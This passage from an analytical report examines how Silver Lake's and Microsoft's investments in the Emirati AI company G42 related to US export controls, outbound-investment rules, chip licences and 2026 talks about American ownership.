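Gallagher's letter mentions Silver Lake once, in the opening paragraph, which describes Mubadala and "U.S. private equity firm Silver Lake" as G42's key investors. Gallagher did not ask Silver Lake to sell its shares, explain what it knew or use its influence. He did not mention Durban, who was a director of both G42 and Dell, one of the suppliers whose technology Gallagher thought was at risk.

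The omission makes sense because the Entity List controls the sale of goods and technology, and owning shares in a listed company does not by itself break its rules. But a listing could have badly hurt the value of Silver Lake's investment, since G42's business depended on American hardware and software. Durban therefore had a strong financial reason to want G42 out of China by late 2023, whatever he had thought of its partners in 2021.

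Neither Silver Lake nor Durban is known to have commented publicly on G42's Chinese ties, either when the firm invested or during the dispute. Their silence is weak evidence of what Durban did in private, because a public comment might have made the dispute worse. But the published accounts of how G42 changed course name many of the people and companies involved, describing pressure from Sullivan, Raimondo, Burns and Gannon, and talks with Microsoft about new infrastructure. None describes a role for Silver Lake, even though it had been on the board for more than two years when Sullivan raised the matter with Tahnoon. If Durban did press G42 to leave its Chinese partners before the US government intervened, he had little visible success, because G42 was still signing up with BGI and buying into ByteDance in 2023.

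## How later American investment came with government conditions

Microsoft's investment in G42 resembled Silver Lake's as a purchase of shares, but differed in that it came with government conditions. On 15 April 2024, Microsoft (2024) announced that it would pay $1.5 billion for a minority stake and that its president, Brad Smith, would join G42's board. It did not disclose the size of the stake, so the price, like Silver Lake's, is a poor guide to G42's value.

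| | Silver Lake, April 2021 | Microsoft, April 2024 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum | About $800 million (unnamed sources) | $1.5 billion (company announcement) |
| Stake | Minority, percentage undisclosed | Minority, percentage undisclosed |
| Board seat | Egon Durban | Brad Smith |
| Government involvement | None publicly known | Both governments consulted on a binding agreement |
| Duties on technology and China | None publicly known | Security standards, customer checks, a ban on Chinese firms training AI models |

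Silver Lake may have asked G42 for promises about China in a private contract, but neither company has disclosed any. There is no public sign that any government took part in the 2021 deal.

Microsoft also became G42's main technology supplier. G42 agreed to move its data platform and other essential systems to Azure, Microsoft's cloud service, and Microsoft was building its own data centres in the UAE. In November 2025 Microsoft put its total spending in the country from 2023 to 2029 at $15.2 billion, about a tenth of which went on its G42 shares. Unlike Silver Lake, which had already handed over its money, Microsoft could withhold technology that G42 needed if G42 broke its promises.

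### The assurance agreement

The Intergovernmental Assurance Agreement is a contract between Microsoft and G42. The companies drafted it in consultation with the American and Emirati governments, and Microsoft says it also made changes that members of Congress suggested. The agreement commits both companies to meet or exceed US standards on cybersecurity, the physical security of data centres, export controls, data protection and responsible AI, and to check who their customers are.

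Smith and other Microsoft executives explained to Reuters in May 2024 how this would work, in an article republished by Free Malaysia Today as *Microsoft’s UAE deal could transfer key US chips, AI tech abroad* (2024). Each company gives security assurances to its own government. G42 must find out who is using Microsoft's technology and keep Chinese firms from training AI models with it. If a Chinese company tried to rent computing power through a front company in a third country, G42 would have to identify the real customer. If G42 let that customer train a model anyway, Microsoft could impose a financial penalty and enforce it through arbitration in London, without relying on an Emirati court. Microsoft said it could then seize G42's assets in many countries.

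The weakness of this arrangement is that Microsoft has to enforce it against a company it partly owns and supplies. A large penalty would reduce the value of Microsoft's stake in G42 and might drive away a customer. But Microsoft needed the Commerce Department's permission to ship advanced chips to the UAE, and a scandal at G42 could have ended that permission. That risk probably gave Microsoft a stronger reason to be strict than the penalties gave G42 to comply.

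The partnership had two phases. In the first, Microsoft would restrict the transfer of sensitive technology to G42. The second could include exports of advanced chips and of model weights, the numbers that an AI model learns in training and that determine how it responds. Copying the weights in effect copies the model. Smith said that nobody could yet encrypt weights while a model was running, and that Microsoft was considering a "vault within a vault", a physically separate part of a data centre with restricted access. The contract covered exports of AI models, which US regulations did not then restrict.

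Lawmakers objected that two private companies were settling these terms behind closed doors. On 10 July 2024 Michael McCaul, then chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee, and John Moolenaar, Gallagher's successor at the select committee, wrote to Sullivan asking that the National Intelligence Council, which coordinates assessments across US intelligence agencies, examine G42's ties to the Chinese Communist Party and military. They wanted the results before any technology, services or research went to G42, and a briefing before the second phase began. They wrote that the second phase would need "significantly more robust national security guard rails" than the first. They did not ask Sullivan to cancel the deal, and they shared the aim of limiting Chinese influence in the Gulf. Such assessments are usually classified, so it is hard to tell whether the council wrote one.

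Commerce approved a chip licence for Microsoft that September, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2024), which cited unnamed people familiar with the deal. The licence covered a data centre that Microsoft operated. Microsoft had to keep out anyone working for an organisation headquartered in China or on the Entity List, and the chips could not be used to train models for people from China or other countries under US arms embargoes. These conditions were stronger than the assurance agreement because Commerce could enforce them directly.

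### The rules for American investors

In 2021 the US government had no programme for reviewing American investment abroad. The Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States (CFIUS) screens foreign investment in American businesses. According to the Congressional Research Service's *Regulation of U.S. Outbound Investment to China* (2026), Congress considered controls on outbound investment in 2018, but diluted or dropped them after pressure from business and tightened export controls instead. CFIUS might in principle have examined Mubadala's purchase of part of Silver Lake, although the stake was under 5%, carried no vote and fell far short of control.

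Sanctions would have barred Silver Lake's purchase if the Treasury had blocked dealings with G42, but there is no sign that it had. Export controls do not cover share purchases. Silver Lake therefore very probably needed no American approval.

The Treasury's outbound-investment rule, in force since 2 January 2025, would probably not have changed this. It prohibits some American investments in Chinese businesses, including those in Hong Kong and Macau, that work on semiconductors, quantum technology or AI, and requires investors to report certain others. The rule does not list the UAE as a country it covers, but an Emirati company could still fall under it if it had close enough ties to China.

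One such tie is Chinese control. The Treasury Department's *Outbound Investment Security Program Frequently Asked Questions* (2024) gives the example of a company based outside China with ten directors, six of them Chinese citizens, which the rule would treat as Chinese. Nothing public suggests that G42 is in this position, since Tahnoon very likely controls it and its known directors are mostly Emirati or American.

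The rule can also cover a company because of what it owns in China. The law firm Covington's *Treasury Department Issues Final Rule to Implement Outbound Investment Executive Order* (2024) explains that more than 50% of the company's revenue, net income, capital expenditure or operating expenses must come from Chinese businesses in the listed technologies. The company must also have a board seat or shares in those businesses, or contractual power over them, according to the text of the regulation on CustomsMobile. G42 says it has sold its Chinese holdings. Even in 2023, a $100 million stake in ByteDance is unlikely to have accounted for half of its income or spending.

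The rule is more likely to affect Durban personally, because it bars Americans from knowingly directing a foreign company into a deal that would be illegal for an American investor. The Treasury gives the example of an American officer of a foreign company who votes to buy shares in a quantum-computer developer covered by the rule. Durban could face the same problem if G42's board voted on such a purchase, but he could avoid a breach by recusing himself. No such rule was in force when G42 bought a stake in ByteDance.

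Congress put the programme into law in December 2025 and added Cuba, Iran, North Korea, Russia and Venezuela to the countries covered. The law may also cover companies under the "direction or control" of Chinese firms or Communist Party members, even without majority ownership. Steptoe's *COINS Act Codifies and Expands Outbound Investment Rules* says the Treasury has until 13 March 2027 to write new regulations, and the existing ones apply until then. The Treasury does not review investments case by case, so an American firm buying shares in G42 today would have to decide for itself whether the regulations applied, and would probably conclude that they did not.

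### Access to chips

The US government had much more power over what G42 could buy. Nvidia could not send its most advanced chips to the UAE without an export licence, however much money G42 had raised. Microsoft's licences were for its own data centres. The licences it obtained under Biden let it build up the equivalent of 21,500 of Nvidia's older A100 chips in the UAE. In September 2025 the Trump administration approved the equivalent of another 60,400, which would almost quadruple the total.

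G42 got its own clearance two months later. TNW's *G42 gave up Huawei, then let Washington watch its data centres* reports that it covered 35,000 GB300-class chips from Nvidia's Blackwell generation. This was more computing power than Microsoft's September approval, despite the smaller number, because Microsoft counted in A100s and one GB300 is as powerful as several of those. But it was only 7% of the 500,000 chips a year that a wider US-UAE partnership could allow. Xiao said in January 2026 that the first deliveries would supply the initial 200 megawatts of a planned one-gigawatt computing cluster.

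In return, G42 agreed to let the US government monitor how it used the chips. Jacob Helberg, an under secretary of state, told a congressional hearing in February 2026 that G42 was building a "common operating picture" of its computing clusters in the UAE. American officials would use it to confirm that nobody was using them in breach of US export rules. The system could detect remote access, which customs checks miss, but only if G42 identified the real customer behind each account. Helberg described only clusters in the UAE, but G42 has since announced data centres in France and Italy.

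At the same hearing, Democrats raised another possible reason for the chip approvals. A company linked to Tahnoon had bought 49% of World Liberty Financial, a Trump family cryptocurrency venture, shortly before Trump returned to office. No investigation has found improper conduct. Helberg rejected the suggestion that the deal had bought access, saying the United States wanted to export AI chips anyway. He also said that, to the best of his knowledge, G42 had cut its ties to China.

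On 10 July 2026 Commerce moved the UAE into a more favoured group of countries for export purposes. The full rule, *Enhanced Favorable Treatment for the United Arab Emirates* (Federal Register, 2026), keeps the licence requirement for advanced chips sent to the UAE but exempts approved buyers. The approved buyers are Emirati government agencies, G42, its subsidiary Core42, and eight American technology companies including Microsoft and OpenAI. Controls on forbidden users still apply, so G42 cannot use the exemption to pass chips to a company on the Entity List.

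G42's and Core42's exemption expires automatically on 6 April 2027 unless the Commerce Department gives notice otherwise. By then they must "become U.S. companies" or apply for a new approval. If they apply, the commerce secretary has 30 days to decide, in consultation with the secretary of state and the national security adviser. Mattone wrote that G42 had nine months to become American, which overstates the requirement, because the company can stay Emirati and apply again. The approval for Microsoft and the other American companies has no expiry date and extends to their subsidiaries.

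### Talks about American ownership

The rule does not define a "U.S. company". The term could mean a company headquartered in the United States, organised under American law, or owned by Americans. A minority American shareholding is evidently not enough, since G42 already had Silver Lake and Microsoft as investors when Commerce set the deadline.

Within days, the Wall Street Journal reported that G42 was considering selling some of its shares to American investors. The Dubai newspaper Al Bayan's *«وول ستريت جورنال»: «جي 42» تبحث بيع أسهم إلى مستثمرين أمريكيين* (2026) relayed the story and presented the possible sale as a sign of growing technological ties between the UAE and the United States. In early September, Bloomberg reported that G42 was in exploratory talks with potential investors to raise billions of dollars, according to Al Bayan's *«جي 42» تدرس جمع مليارات الدولارات* (2026).

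Later that month, Bloomberg reported, citing unnamed people familiar with the matter, that G42 executives had held exploratory talks about selling a majority stake to American companies. According to TNW's summary, G42 was also considering a new vehicle established in the United States and had made no final decision. G42 told Bloomberg that it does not comment on confidential discussions. No agreed sale appears to have become public by early December 2026, four months before the exemption expires.

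A majority sale would be a far bigger change than the investments of 2021 and 2024, because Tahnoon would have to give up control. If Commerce counted all American shareholders together, Silver Lake's shares would help G42 meet the test. For example, if Silver Lake and Microsoft each held 10%, other Americans would need slightly more than 30%. If one American company bought a majority by itself, it would also have to keep G42 from making investments in China that the outbound rule prohibits. That rule probably does not cover G42 today.

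### How much the American shareholders mattered

Early American shareholders may have eased G42's move towards the United States, but most of the evidence concerns Microsoft. Azure gave G42 a replacement for systems it had built with Huawei's help. *The White House explains why it liked Microsoft’s investment* (Lim, 2024) reports that the White House technology adviser Tarun Chhabra called the partnership a "positive development" for this reason. Microsoft's chip licences may also have set a precedent. Semafor's *Microsoft says UAE AI chip approval ‘first step’ for Emirati access* reports that the company described its 2025 approval as a "first step" towards Emirati access. G42's own clearance soon followed.

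The argument is mostly conjecture in Silver Lake's case. Its investment showed that a well-known American firm could own part of G42 without the US government publicly objecting, which may have reassured Microsoft. Durban could also have told G42's leaders how their Chinese partnerships looked to Americans. But Microsoft did not mention Silver Lake when it announced its investment or in its 2025 account of the partnership.

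There is better evidence that American shareholders had little influence until the US government set conditions. G42 was still making new deals with Chinese companies in 2023, when Durban was on its board. Tahnoon oversaw the fund that later took over G42's Chinese holdings, according to a Bloomberg report cited by Axios. If that is right, he still oversaw them despite American pressure and an American director. US officials also delayed Microsoft's licence for chips, despite its $1.5 billion investment, because of the risk that technology would reach China.

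Commerce justified the July 2026 rule by citing military cooperation against Iran, trade, Emirati investment in the United States and a May 2025 technology agreement between the two governments. These reasons also have little to do with who owned G42's shares. The Wall Street Journal reported, according to TNW, that Tahnoon had directly approached the White House after the war with Iran began. He had access to American officials that no private-equity firm could have given him.

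The second explanation fits the evidence much better for Silver Lake. Microsoft is harder to judge because it was both a shareholder and the company through which the US government imposed its conditions. Microsoft's technology probably made it easier for G42 to leave Huawei, but the White House had already asked G42 to choose, and G42 had publicly promised to leave Huawei four months before Microsoft announced its investment.
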